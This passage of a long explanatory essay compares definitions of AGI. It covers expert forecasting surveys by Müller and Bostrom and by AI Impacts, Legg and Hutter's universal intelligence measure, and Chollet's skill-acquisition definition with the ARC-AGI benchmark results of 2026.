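| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited living authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
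| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The overall median of 2040 largely reflects the answers of participants in the AGI conferences, who supplied 42% of the responses and were the only group with a median before 2048. Müller and Bostrom described them as committed to the view that AI research should return to general intelligence, so it isn't surprising that they expected high-level machine intelligence sooner. Müller and Bostrom gave the overall result as "2040-50", which better represents the other three groups.

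The medians also exclude everyone who answered "never". Seven people gave that answer for the 50% question and 28 (16.5%) for the 90% question, so including them would push the median date for 90% later.

People who thought the idea was confused may not have answered. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the 2011 conference and a famous critic of AI, refused to respond to "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom tried to check for this by pressing 28 of the people who hadn't replied, but only three did. Their answers gave no sign that non-respondents expected HLMI later, though three answers are too few to show much either way.

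Survey results seem to depend heavily on the question asked. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years since the Dartmouth workshop, the organizers asked when machines would be able to simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of 123 people, 41% answered "never" and another 41% said it would take more than 50 years. Six years later, only 4% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents said that HLMI would never reach a 50% probability. The surveys had different audiences, which limits the comparison, but simulating "every other aspect of human intelligence" is a far more demanding standard than being able to carry out most professions.

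Müller and Bostrom summarized their results in looser terms than they had used in the question. They wrote that experts expected AI systems to "reach overall human ability" by 2040–50, but they had asked only about machines that could do most human professions. Such a machine could still be very bad at the remaining professions, or at raising a child.

The survey also described superintelligence in terms of jobs. Respondents estimated how likely it was that, once HLMI existed, there would be a machine that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". The median answers were 10% within two years and 75% within 30 years, while the most-cited authors gave 5% and 50%. "Most professions" is narrower than the "practically every field" of Bostrom's own definition, so these numbers aren't quite forecasts of superintelligence in his sense.

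### How AI Impacts changed the definition

In 2016, Katja Grace, John Salvatier and three colleagues ran a survey for AI Impacts. They wanted HLMI to capture the ideas of "human-level AI" and "general AI", and started from Müller and Bostrom's definition. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), they made it stricter partly because they feared that people had taken the earlier definition to mean a fairly low level of performance.

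The survey defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human ...". It asked respondents to "ignore aspects of tasks for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as being accepted as a jury member, and to consider "feasibility, not adoption".

AI Impacts asked a smaller group of respondents about full automation of labor (FAOL) instead. FAOL arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable". An occupation is "fully automatable" once unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The same two instructions about human advantages and feasibility apply.

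Suppose an economy has ten professions, and an AI system does six of them exactly as well as the typical worker, at twice the cost. The system meets the 2012 definition, because six out of ten is most, matching the typical worker is enough, and Müller and Bostrom didn't mention price. It fails both of AI Impacts' definitions for three separate reasons. It can't do four of the professions, it is no better than people at the other six, and it costs more. Even if its makers cut the price by 90% and improved it until it beat every worker in nine of the ten professions, it would still fail, because both definitions require it to beat workers in the tenth as well.

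The definition also requires machines to work "unaided". Many AI systems do good work when a person sets up the task, checks the output and corrects the mistakes. A system that helps a lawyer draft contracts in half the time is very useful, but it has not done the lawyer's job unaided.

AI Impacts made the definition easier to meet in one respect. Müller and Bostrom asked about *one* machine intelligence that can carry out most professions. AI Impacts asks about "machines", so one machine could do accounting and another surgery. A world with thousands of narrow systems, one for each task, could therefore have HLMI without having any general system. This may not matter much in practice, since it is hard to imagine engineers covering every task without a system that can learn new ones. But it is a strange result for a definition meant to capture general AI, and such a collection would not be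 AGI by Bostrom and Yudkowsky's description.

The exception for intrinsic human advantages is hard to apply. It clearly covers jury service, because the law requires jurors to be people. But some patients would prefer a human therapist to an equally skilled machine, and some audiences would rather watch a human pianist. Respondents can ignore these preferences, and expect HLMI sooner, if they count as an intrinsic advantage of being human. But if satisfying them is part of doing the job well, machines may never do every task better.

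AI Impacts also asked about superintelligence, meaning machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions". It explained "vastly better" as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper". A machine that only equaled the best humans in every profession would therefore qualify if it cost almost nothing to run. It would not meet Bostrom's 1998 definition, which required superintelligence to be "much smarter than the best human brains".

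### Results from 2016 to 2023

The 2016 survey went to authors at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 of them responded. AI Impacts repeated it in 2022 and again in October 2023, when it wrote to authors from six leading publication venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in 2025, report the following dates for a 50% chance of each milestone:

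| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The forecast date for HLMI barely changed over six years, then became 13 years earlier within a single year. The release of ChatGPT between the last two surveys is the obvious explanation. In 2023, the researchers also gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of FAOL by 2037.

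Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%, so these dates aren't the median respondent's answer. An average like this can conceal deep disagreement. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalyzed the 2023 answers and found that the probabilities given for FAOL by 2080 and by 2100 cluster near zero and near one. Few of these researchers thought full automation by 2100 was about as likely as not, although the average suggests roughly that.

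*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 survey, points out that less demanding definitions should produce earlier forecasts, other things being equal. The gap between these dates and Müller and Bostrom's 2040 therefore may not mean that experts became more pessimistic between 2013 and 2016. A fairer comparison is between the most-cited authors in the earlier survey, whose median was 2050, and the 2016 respondents who answered a question in the same form, whose median was 2057. The difference is only seven years, even though AI Impacts had replaced "most" professions with "every" task and added a condition about price. Respondents in both surveys may have mostly forecast their own idea of human-level AI and paid little attention to the definition.

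### Why every job takes longer than every task

In all three surveys, researchers expected HLMI more than sixty years before full automation of labor (FAOL). This order is strange because an occupation is made up of tasks, or is itself one big task, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation too. If anything, HLMI is the harder of the two, since there are tasks that nobody does for a living. AI Impacts concluded in 2016 that HLMI is logically required to come after FAOL.

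Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the FAOL question. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the difference in answers must come from the questions and not from the people.

Some of the answers are hard to take at face value. In 2016, people whom AI Impacts asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years gave a median of 10%, while the median for FAOL over the same period was 0.01%. The typical answer put machines that can do every task 40 years away, but machines that can do the job of an AI researcher 50 years away. Perhaps AI researchers consider their own profession unusually hard to automate, but research is itself a task, so machines that can do every task could also do research.

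Grace and colleagues write, "We do not know what accounts for this gap in forecasts." They suggest that it may be a framing effect, meaning that people answered what is really the same question differently because of how it was asked. They also note that only the people asked about HLMI were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering, the people asked about FAOL had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated.

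The disruption clause is unlikely to explain much of the gap, because to add around seventy years, researchers would have to expect wars or other disasters to hold back science for most of the century. The warm-up questions are a more likely explanation. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon, and then the hardest job they can think of, will probably remember those cases when asked about all jobs. The 2016 answers fit this explanation. The median respondent put a 50% chance on automating one of the last occupations in 100 years, and on full automation in 90. Full automation can't come first, but the two numbers are close enough to suggest that people used one to answer the other. Someone asked about "every task" has no such list in mind and may think of the tasks AI researchers usually work with, such as recognizing images or translating text.

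Some respondents may also have answered as if the question were about adoption, although the survey told them to consider feasibility instead. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* makes this mistake when it describes FAOL as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment". That requirement would justify a later date. If professional analysts can misread the question with the report in front of them, busy researchers answering the survey could too.

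If the warm-up questions are the main cause, it isn't obvious which date to trust. The FAOL answers may be better because those respondents had thought about real jobs first, or too pessimistic because they had dwelt on the hardest cases. Adamczewski avoids the choice by combining the two sets of answers, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He also found that other people had reported the earlier HLMI date far more often than the FAOL date. Combining the answers makes sense if both questions are about the same event, but if respondents understood them as different events, 2073 isn't a forecast for either one.

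The surveys show another framing effect, unrelated to the definition. AI Impacts asked about the same belief in two ways. Half of the respondents gave the year in which a milestone would reach a given probability, and the other half gave its probability by a given year. In 2023, according to Adamczewski, the median respondent in the first group expected a 50% chance of HLMI in 20 years, while the median respondent in the second gave it a 30% chance in 20 years and a 50% chance only in 40. Müller and Bostrom asked only for years, which produces earlier dates. This is another reason not to compare their 2040 estimate directly with AI Impacts' combined figures.

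Grace and colleagues accept that effects of this size count against the accuracy of the forecasts. The 2023 respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 also suggests they had the order wrong. Such errors matter especially for HLMI, because its date depends on the last task machines learn, and researchers seem to be poor at judging which tasks will come last.

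### Surveys since 2023

AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024, but in October 2025 its leader, Grace, still described the results as "coming soon" in *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology*. An overview of AGI forecasting from early 2026 still used the 2023 survey as the most recent large one. The figures of 2047 and 2116 therefore come from people who answered in October 2023, before any of the systems that now prompt claims of AGI had been built.

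More recent expert forecasts use yet another definition. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel of AI experts and successful forecasters about AGI. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every "primarily non-physical occupation", on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each. The system may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

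The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039.

The panel's definition is easier to meet than HLMI in three ways, which might have led to an earlier date than the AI Impacts survey's 2047. It leaves out physical work, tolerates failure on a tenth of the tasks, and allows a price that HLMI rules out. The system in the ten-profession example would qualify on price even at twice the cost of a worker. But the panel's definition also sets a higher human standard, the top tenth of professionals, and the experts were forecasting when a majority of their colleagues would *agree* that AGI exists, which could take years longer than building it.

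The panel may also be underestimating the pace of progress. It predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours, about double the figure when the survey opened.

### The 2012 definition and the systems of late 2026

To apply Müller and Bostrom's definition to Claude Fable 5.2 or Astra, one has to decide what a profession is and whether physical jobs count, but not what intelligence is.

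"Profession" can mean any occupation or only the kind that requires long study, like law, medicine or accounting. The wider meaning seems closer to what Müller and Bostrom intended, since they wrote of "the professions most working people do", and most working people are not lawyers or doctors. Under that meaning, the definition does not exclude cooks, nurses, electricians or drivers.

The survey answers are weak evidence that respondents were thinking mostly of desk work. Before giving any dates, they chose from a list the research approaches that might contribute most to HLMI. Only 4% chose robotics, but 35% chose "embodied systems", meaning AI that learns through a body.

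If physical jobs count, no system of late 2026 is close to high-level machine intelligence. A language model can give instructions for rewiring a kitchen, but it can't do the work. Many jobs that people don't think of as manual also have a physical side. Doctors examine patients, for example, and teachers keep control of classrooms.

The answer is less clear for desk jobs. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 judgments from experienced workers on how well AI did over 6,000 text-based tasks drawn from a US government database of occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. Current models are a year newer and presumably do better.

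This is impressive, but it isn't yet evidence that AI can carry out most desk professions. The researchers chose tasks that a language model could attempt, so the results don't cover the parts of a job that it can't. Their forecasts for 2030 refer to "minimally sufficient quality", which could be lower than what a typical worker produces. A profession also involves more than one task. If a job required ten such tasks in a row, and a system had an independent 70% chance of succeeding at each, it would complete all ten less than 3% of the time. The odds are better in real jobs, because workers notice and fix mistakes, and AI systems can do some of this too. Still, success on separate tasks overstates how well a system would do the whole job.

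Most workers don't expect AI to take over their work soon. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey published by Anthropic, reports that 5% of US workers expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current job by 2030, compared with over half of Anthropic's own staff. The staff know the newest models better than most people, but they also work at a company that sells them, and much of their work is the sort that AI does best. Even the optimists' forecast was for 2030, which suggests that few people in either group think AI can already do their whole job.

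The 2012 definition, read in the most natural way, has not been met. The most lenient reading counts only desk professions, weights them equally regardless of how many people work in them, and compares the machine with a random adult instead of a trained worker. A current model very probably writes better code, translates more accurately and knows more tax law than that adult, so on this reading HLMI already exists. Probably no one who answered the survey in 2012 had this reading in mind.

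AI Impacts' definitions are much less flexible because they require machines to be able to do *every* task. Confirming this would be nearly impossible, since nobody has a complete list of tasks, but a single task that machines can't do is enough to rule it out. The 2023 survey asked about one that they still can't do, installing the wiring in a house.

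## Definitions based on the ability to learn

A definition based on jobs, such as the surveys' high-level machine intelligence, covers what a machine can do but not how it gained that ability. Two other definitions make learning central. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg, who also suggested the name AGI, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter score a system by how much it would achieve across every environment that a computer could simulate, most of which would be new to it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet measures a system by how little preparation it needs to become good at something new. Both works define intelligence in general rather than AGI, but Chollet's definition has since become the basis of a well-known standard for AGI.

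### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2005), in *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents*, described intelligence as the "general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They outlined a mathematical measure based on this description in the same paper and developed it in full in 2007.

In their setup, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The reward replaces instructions, because a trainer can't explain a goal in words to a dog or to a machine that has no language. The trainer can still reward the right behavior and let the learner work out what earned it.

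One of their examples is a game in which the environment tosses two coins each round and the agent guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess earns a dollar. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one. If they are heavily biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess. Nobody tells the agent about the bias, so it has to learn the environment to do well.

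The full measure is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent, and μ (mu) is one environment.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. It is never more than 1, because Legg and Hutter admit only environments that cap the total.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity, because a short loop can print them. A long random string almost always has high complexity.
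- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- Σ (sigma) means adding up the weighted rewards over all the environments that a computer could simulate and that respect the cap.
- Υ (upsilon) is the total, which is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights are needed because there are infinitely many environments, and equal weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next, but 58 would be wrong on an IQ test. Giving simple environments more weight rewards agents that try simple explanations first.

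A toy example with three environments shows how the weights work. The specialist below collects all of the possible reward in the simplest environment and none in the other two, while the generalist collects half in each.

| Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 1/4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Universal intelligence** | | **0.25** | **about 0.20** |

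The specialist scores higher, which is odd for a measure of general intelligence. The simplest environment has more weight than the other two combined, so the generalist would have to collect about 62% of the reward in every environment to catch up. A system can therefore make up for failing in many complex environments by doing very well in a few simple ones, so "general" in this measure doesn't mean competent in most environments.

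A specialist that was perfect only in the complex 5-bit environment would do much worse, scoring 0.03. The full measure has infinitely many environments instead of three, but it also gives simpler environments more weight. An environment that takes 20 more bits to describe counts about a millionth as much. Chess takes a fairly long program to describe, so Deep Blue gets almost no credit for playing chess and none for anything else.

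Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a very crude learner that keeps a table of its observations, actions and rewards. This learner usually repeats whatever has worked best, but one time in ten it tries something at random. It would play chess very badly, but it can learn simple regularities in almost any environment. Agents that remember more steps or plan further ahead rank higher still. AIXI, a theoretical agent from Hutter's earlier work, ranks highest. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, treats simpler ones as more likely, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI because it requires impossible calculations.

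Bostrom and Yudkowsky judged Deep Blue in much the same way a few years later, although it sounds perverse to rank a lookup table above a chess champion.

### Objections to universal intelligence

Nobody can calculate a system's universal intelligence, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a test, and they compare intelligence to randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity of any kind, although nobody can check for every kind. If they had defined it as a sequence that passes a fixed list of checks, someone could have built a patterned sequence that passed them all. Developers can similarly train an AI system to pass a benchmark without giving it the intelligence the benchmark is meant to measure, which seems a good reason to keep the definition and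 the test separate.

It still leaves the problem of what to measure. Legg and Hutter suggested running an agent in a large sample of simulated environments and replacing K with a similar quantity that also counts a program's running time, which makes it computable. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on the problem in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and acknowledged that building a practical test "is not straightforward". An older, related test, the C-Test, works in practice, and people have taken it. Test-takers give the next letter in sequences such as a, d, g, j, each graded for difficulty by a computable measure of complexity. But the C-Test measures only prediction, and the person or machine taking it never has to act on an environment to learn about it.

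Complexity also depends on the programming language, or in Legg and Hutter's terms, on the "reference machine" that runs the programs. They reply that any such machine can imitate any other by using a translation program, so the choice of machine can change an environment's complexity by no more than the length of that program. This limit still allows large changes in the weights, because they depend exponentially on complexity. A difference of 10 bits changes a weight by a factor of 1,024. In the toy case, a language that swapped the complexities of the 2-bit and 5-bit environments would cut the specialist's score from 0.25 to 0.03 and leave the generalist's unchanged, reversing their ranking.

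Legg and Hutter concede that the ranking of agents can depend on the machine. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent systems if the machine is simple, but say they know of no elegant solution. The measure can probably still distinguish an excellent learner from a terrible one, but it would be a poor way to settle whether one leading AI model is slightly more intelligent than another.

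*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the idea of judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor in weighting those environments. The weighting is also doubtful in practice, because describing a hospital or a courtroom takes an enormous amount of information, so the environments people care about most count for almost nothing.

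The uneven weights do have the advantage of avoiding the "no free lunch" argument that general intelligence is impossible. The theorem behind that argument assumes that every problem counts equally. Legg and Hutter point out that problems don't count equally in their measure, so one agent can be better than another overall.

The measure's biggest gap as a definition of AGI is that it has no human threshold. Legg and Hutter don't know what a person would score. People should do well in very simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialized for processing human sensory input. They wonder whether some machine learning algorithms might do about as well as people in unfamiliar environments. They left humans out deliberately, because an IQ score compares one person with a population, and they thought a population that included machines would change too quickly to be a useful standard.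 That makes sense for comparing arbitrary machines, but it means there is no value of Υ at which a machine counts as AGI. Legg's later "Minimal AGI" does use a human standard.

Legg and Hutter judge a system's intelligence by its results, regardless of how it gets them. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a huge table. Many people feel that such a machine wouldn't be intelligent, but under this definition it would be if it did well in enough environments. Legg and Hutter also don't lower a system's score for using more computing power. They write that a rat with human abilities wouldn't be more intelligent than a person just because its brain is smaller. Speed of learning does affect the score, because a slow learner misses rewards while it works out what to do. But a system that has the right knowledge built in doesn't have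 to learn, so it misses no rewards this way.

### Skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet objects to that last feature. He argues that high skill at a task doesn't show intelligence, because developers can raise a system's skill as much as they like by building in knowledge (priors) or by giving it more training data (experience).

Chess shows why people find it hard to accept that skill is not the same as intelligence. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, using abilities that could have gone into learning something else, so it is reasonable to conclude that the person is intelligent. A chess program may play just as well because its programmers wrote good rules for searching through moves, in which case its play mostly reflects their intelligence.

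AI researchers have long complained that critics keep changing the standard for intelligence, saying "that's not thinking" whenever a computer masters something new. Chollet agrees with the critics that these programs don't think. He argues that no single task can show intelligence unless the task is itself to learn a wide range of new tasks.

He therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, which depends on the scope of the tasks, the difficulty of generalizing to them, and the system's priors and experience. Difficulty here means roughly how far the new situations are from what the system has been prepared for. A system rates higher if it becomes skilled at tasks far from its preparation, and lower if it needed a lot of priors and experience to do so.

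Suppose two programs play a card game equally well, but one has practiced ten million games and the other fifty. If both finish training before the test begins, they earn the same reward, so the game adds the same amount to each one's universal intelligence. Under Chollet's definition, the second program is far more intelligent because it reached the same skill with much less practice.

Psychologists similarly distinguish crystallized intelligence, or accumulated knowledge and skill, from fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems. Chollet says that Legg and Hutter's sentence, which by 2007 served as a summary of some 70 definitions, combines the two, since "achieving goals" is about skill and "a wide range of environments" is about adapting. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) notes that people usually call a child gifted for learning quickly and are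 less impressed by a "walking encyclopedia".

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a conversation, describes learning efficiency as one sign of intelligence but expresses doubt that the "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. This doubt seems justified, because an experienced judge who has become slow to learn may still reason better about a difficult case than a quick student, and most people would call that ability intelligence too.

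### The ARC-AGI tests

The 2019 paper came with a set of puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, a "before" and an "after", and the solver has to work out the rule that connects them and apply it to a new grid. In a typical puzzle, the "before" grids have green lines on a black background, and some of the lines form closed loops. In the "after" grids, the space inside each closed loop is yellow. The solver has to notice that only closed loops are filled, then fill the loops in a larger grid that has more of them.

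The puzzles require no language or school knowledge. Chollet designed them around prior knowledge as close as possible to what people are born with, so that humans and machines would start from about the same place. Each puzzle has a different rule, which limits how much a system can gain by memorizing earlier puzzles. ARC-AGI-2 has the same format but is harder for machines.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) write that a player gets a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors and a set of permitted actions. The player isn't told what the colors represent or how to win. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, but the player has to discover by trial and error what it controls, what is dangerous and where to go.

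The human baseline comes from about 500 members of the public, whom the testers did not select for skill at puzzles. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a post from ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet started to run the tests, participants received $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they completed. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who finished it. An AI system scores 100% if it completes every level of every game without exceeding the baseline. People who gave up on a level don't affect its baseline, so the standard is somewhat higher than a typical member of the public's performance.

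Scores on all three tests have risen very fast. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition scored 24%, at a cost of 20 cents per puzzle. A year later, the winner scored 91.25% and three other teams passed 85%, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*. The large commercial models score even higher. The table combines ARC Prize's results list with the scores Faisal gives for the foundation's standard software on ARC-AGI-3.

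| Model, 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard software | ARC-AGI-3, best listed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (July) | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 98.5% | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

The July result is the strangest, because GPT-5.6 had almost mastered the puzzles but could barely play the games. This is partly because exploring an unknown game is different from inferring a rule from given examples. Some smaller models still show the same pattern. For example, Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

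The testing software also lowered GPT-5.6's scores. OpenAI writes in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that it was puzzled that a model that had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics did so badly at simple games. The standard software discarded the model's reasoning after each move and kept only the notes it had written. OpenAI let the model retain its reasoning and compress its history when the history grew too long. No leading model had got past the first of the six levels in one game. With the two settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol, the version OpenAI was testing, solved all six.

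Playing under the standard software is a little like playing with amnesia and a notebook. The human players could remember their earlier reasoning, so the scores with retained reasoning are probably better for comparing AI with people. The standard software is better for comparing different companies' models, because it handles them all identically.

There has to be some limit on helpful software, though. Zeng and colleagues built a system called Schema that has a model write the rules of a game as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% without Schema and 95.35% with it, although some of the gain came from replaying weak games at a higher effort setting and keeping the better result. In Chollet's terms, Zeng and colleagues supplied some of the priors. Chollet told The Decoder, a news site, that he rules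 out software "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but allows general settings available to every customer.

Despite that limit, the 2026 models learn impressively well within a game. With retained reasoning, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had predicted that AI systems would still need more exploration than people even after they could finish the games, and it now accepts that this was wrong. Astra wrote notes in its own shorthand, recording where objects were and the required order of moves. Once a leading model has understood how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

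It is less clear that the scores measure intelligence as Chollet defined it. They count the actions a model takes inside a game but not the text and code it trained on beforehand, and his definition counts both. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small model that Vakde trained from scratch in an hour and a half on a single graphics card, using only about a thousand puzzles. It solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde considers the benchmark unsolved if what matters is learning from little data. By Chollet's definition, a model that scores 98.5% after training on a large part of the internet isn't obviously more intelligent than Vakde's.

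Developers can generate huge numbers of puzzles like those in the first two ARC-AGI tests and train on them, even if reading the internet shouldn't help with puzzles that need only what a small child knows. Chollet wanted to rule out skill gained through this kind of training. This is a reason to put more weight on ARC-AGI-3, whose games are harder to prepare for, than on the first two tests.

Aguilera Briones raises a different worry, that tests of this kind may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle instead of general intelligence. Moving from puzzles to games helps, but the games still use small colored grids. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* calls the games the "lowest common denominator" of novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation, which real tasks also demand. If that is right, a system that fails at the games will probably struggle with unfamiliar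 tasks elsewhere, but it could still struggle with those tasks after succeeding at the games, because real tasks demand other things as well.

### What would count as AGI

ARC Prize considers a system AGI if it can learn any skill that people can learn, and can do so "as efficiently as a human can". Unlike universal intelligence, this definition is relative to human ability. It is also extremely demanding, because "any" seems to include physical skills such as plumbing.

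"As efficiently" could refer to actions, money or energy. ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency in actions, and by that measure the best models have overtaken people. But Astra's 99.9% run cost nearly $19,000, while the human players cost about $13 per game they attempted. The foundation also calculated that the energy a player's brain uses on one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. Chollet's definition is mainly about experience, so actions are the right thing to count, but someone who judged efficiency by money or energy could conclude that the models are still behind people.

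Chollet and his colleagues have always treated the ARC-AGI tests as a way of ruling AGI out. In a comment that the programmer Simon Willison reposted in 2025, Chollet wrote that failing ARC-AGI-1 meant "a near-total inability to adapt", while passing it showed only that a system's fluid intelligence wasn't zero. Lukas Donkers, the first game developer to work on ARC-AGI-3, said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that a perfect score wouldn't mean AGI had arrived, but that people could be very confident it hadn't as long as the test remained unsolved.

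Since September 2026, that second half no longer gives skeptics much support, at least if retained reasoning is allowed. ARC Prize calls Astra's result a "step-change" in capabilities but declines to call the model AGI, mainly because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is messier. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard software, where Claude Fable 5.2 has the best score so far, 81.2%.

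The foundation said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it isn't quite fair to accuse it of moving the goalposts again, even though it plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. But tests that can only rule AGI out will never show that it has arrived. The foundation describes its aim as measuring the "residual gap" between AI and AGI, so presumably AGI would have arrived once nobody could design a test on which people learn more efficiently than machines. That could take a long time to establish, because a failure to find such a test might only mean that the designers had run out of ideas.

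The next test may also change what the series compares. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4 will focus on invention, meaning tasks that require new ideas. The test will fit the foundation's definition if most people can do these tasks, but if only exceptional people can, a machine could fail it and still learn as well as a typical person. The foundation has said that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Claude in November 2026, drew on the same abilities as ARC-AGI-3, but very few people could have contributed to that proof.

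### Learning a job and doing one

A system can meet a definition based on jobs without meeting one based on learning, and vice versa. If a company trained a system on millions of recorded cases from each of several hundred occupations, until it did most of them as well as a typical worker, the system would meet Müller and Bostrom's definition of high-level machine intelligence. But it might need another million examples to learn new accounting software that office staff get used to in a week. On Chollet's definition, this system isn't very intelligent, because each of its skills required its own large set of training data. Its universal intelligence could be low too, since it would fail in countless simple environments that resemble no occupation.

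Suppose a machine learns as quickly as a bright child but starts out knowing almost nothing, like the toddler Bostrom used as a model for a machine in 2000. At first it can't do any job, so it fails every definition based on professions, but it might already be at human level on Chollet's definition. After some years of teaching, it might also pass Nilsson's employment test, and it could go on to learn jobs that don't exist yet.

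The first machine can take someone's job even though it learns slowly. Definitions based on jobs capture that kind of effect better than definitions based on learning, at least while the work stays the same. Learning ability matters more for predicting what a system will be able to do in a few years, or in a situation its makers didn't foresee.

*Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) proposes measuring both what a system has learned, which it treats as a stock, and how efficiently the system learns, which it treats as a flow. It defines learning efficiency as the useful structure a system gains divided by the energy it dissipates while learning. A trained system that has stopped learning scores zero on this measure, though it is still as capable as before, so the paper counts accumulated structure separately. Chollet's definition can avoid the zero by measuring how efficiently a system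 *would* learn a new task, but it still doesn't count what the system already knows.

The leading models of late 2026 have traits of both imaginary machines. Most of their professional skill comes from enormous amounts of training data, but the ARC-AGI-3 results show that they can also learn something unfamiliar in very few steps. They usually don't retain what they learn that way, because companies don't normally update a released model after each session. Unless someone saves its notes, Astra has to work out the same maze again the next time it plays. A human employee keeps what she learned last month and builds on it, which is a large part of how people become good at their jobs. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test for this, because it measures learning within a single game.

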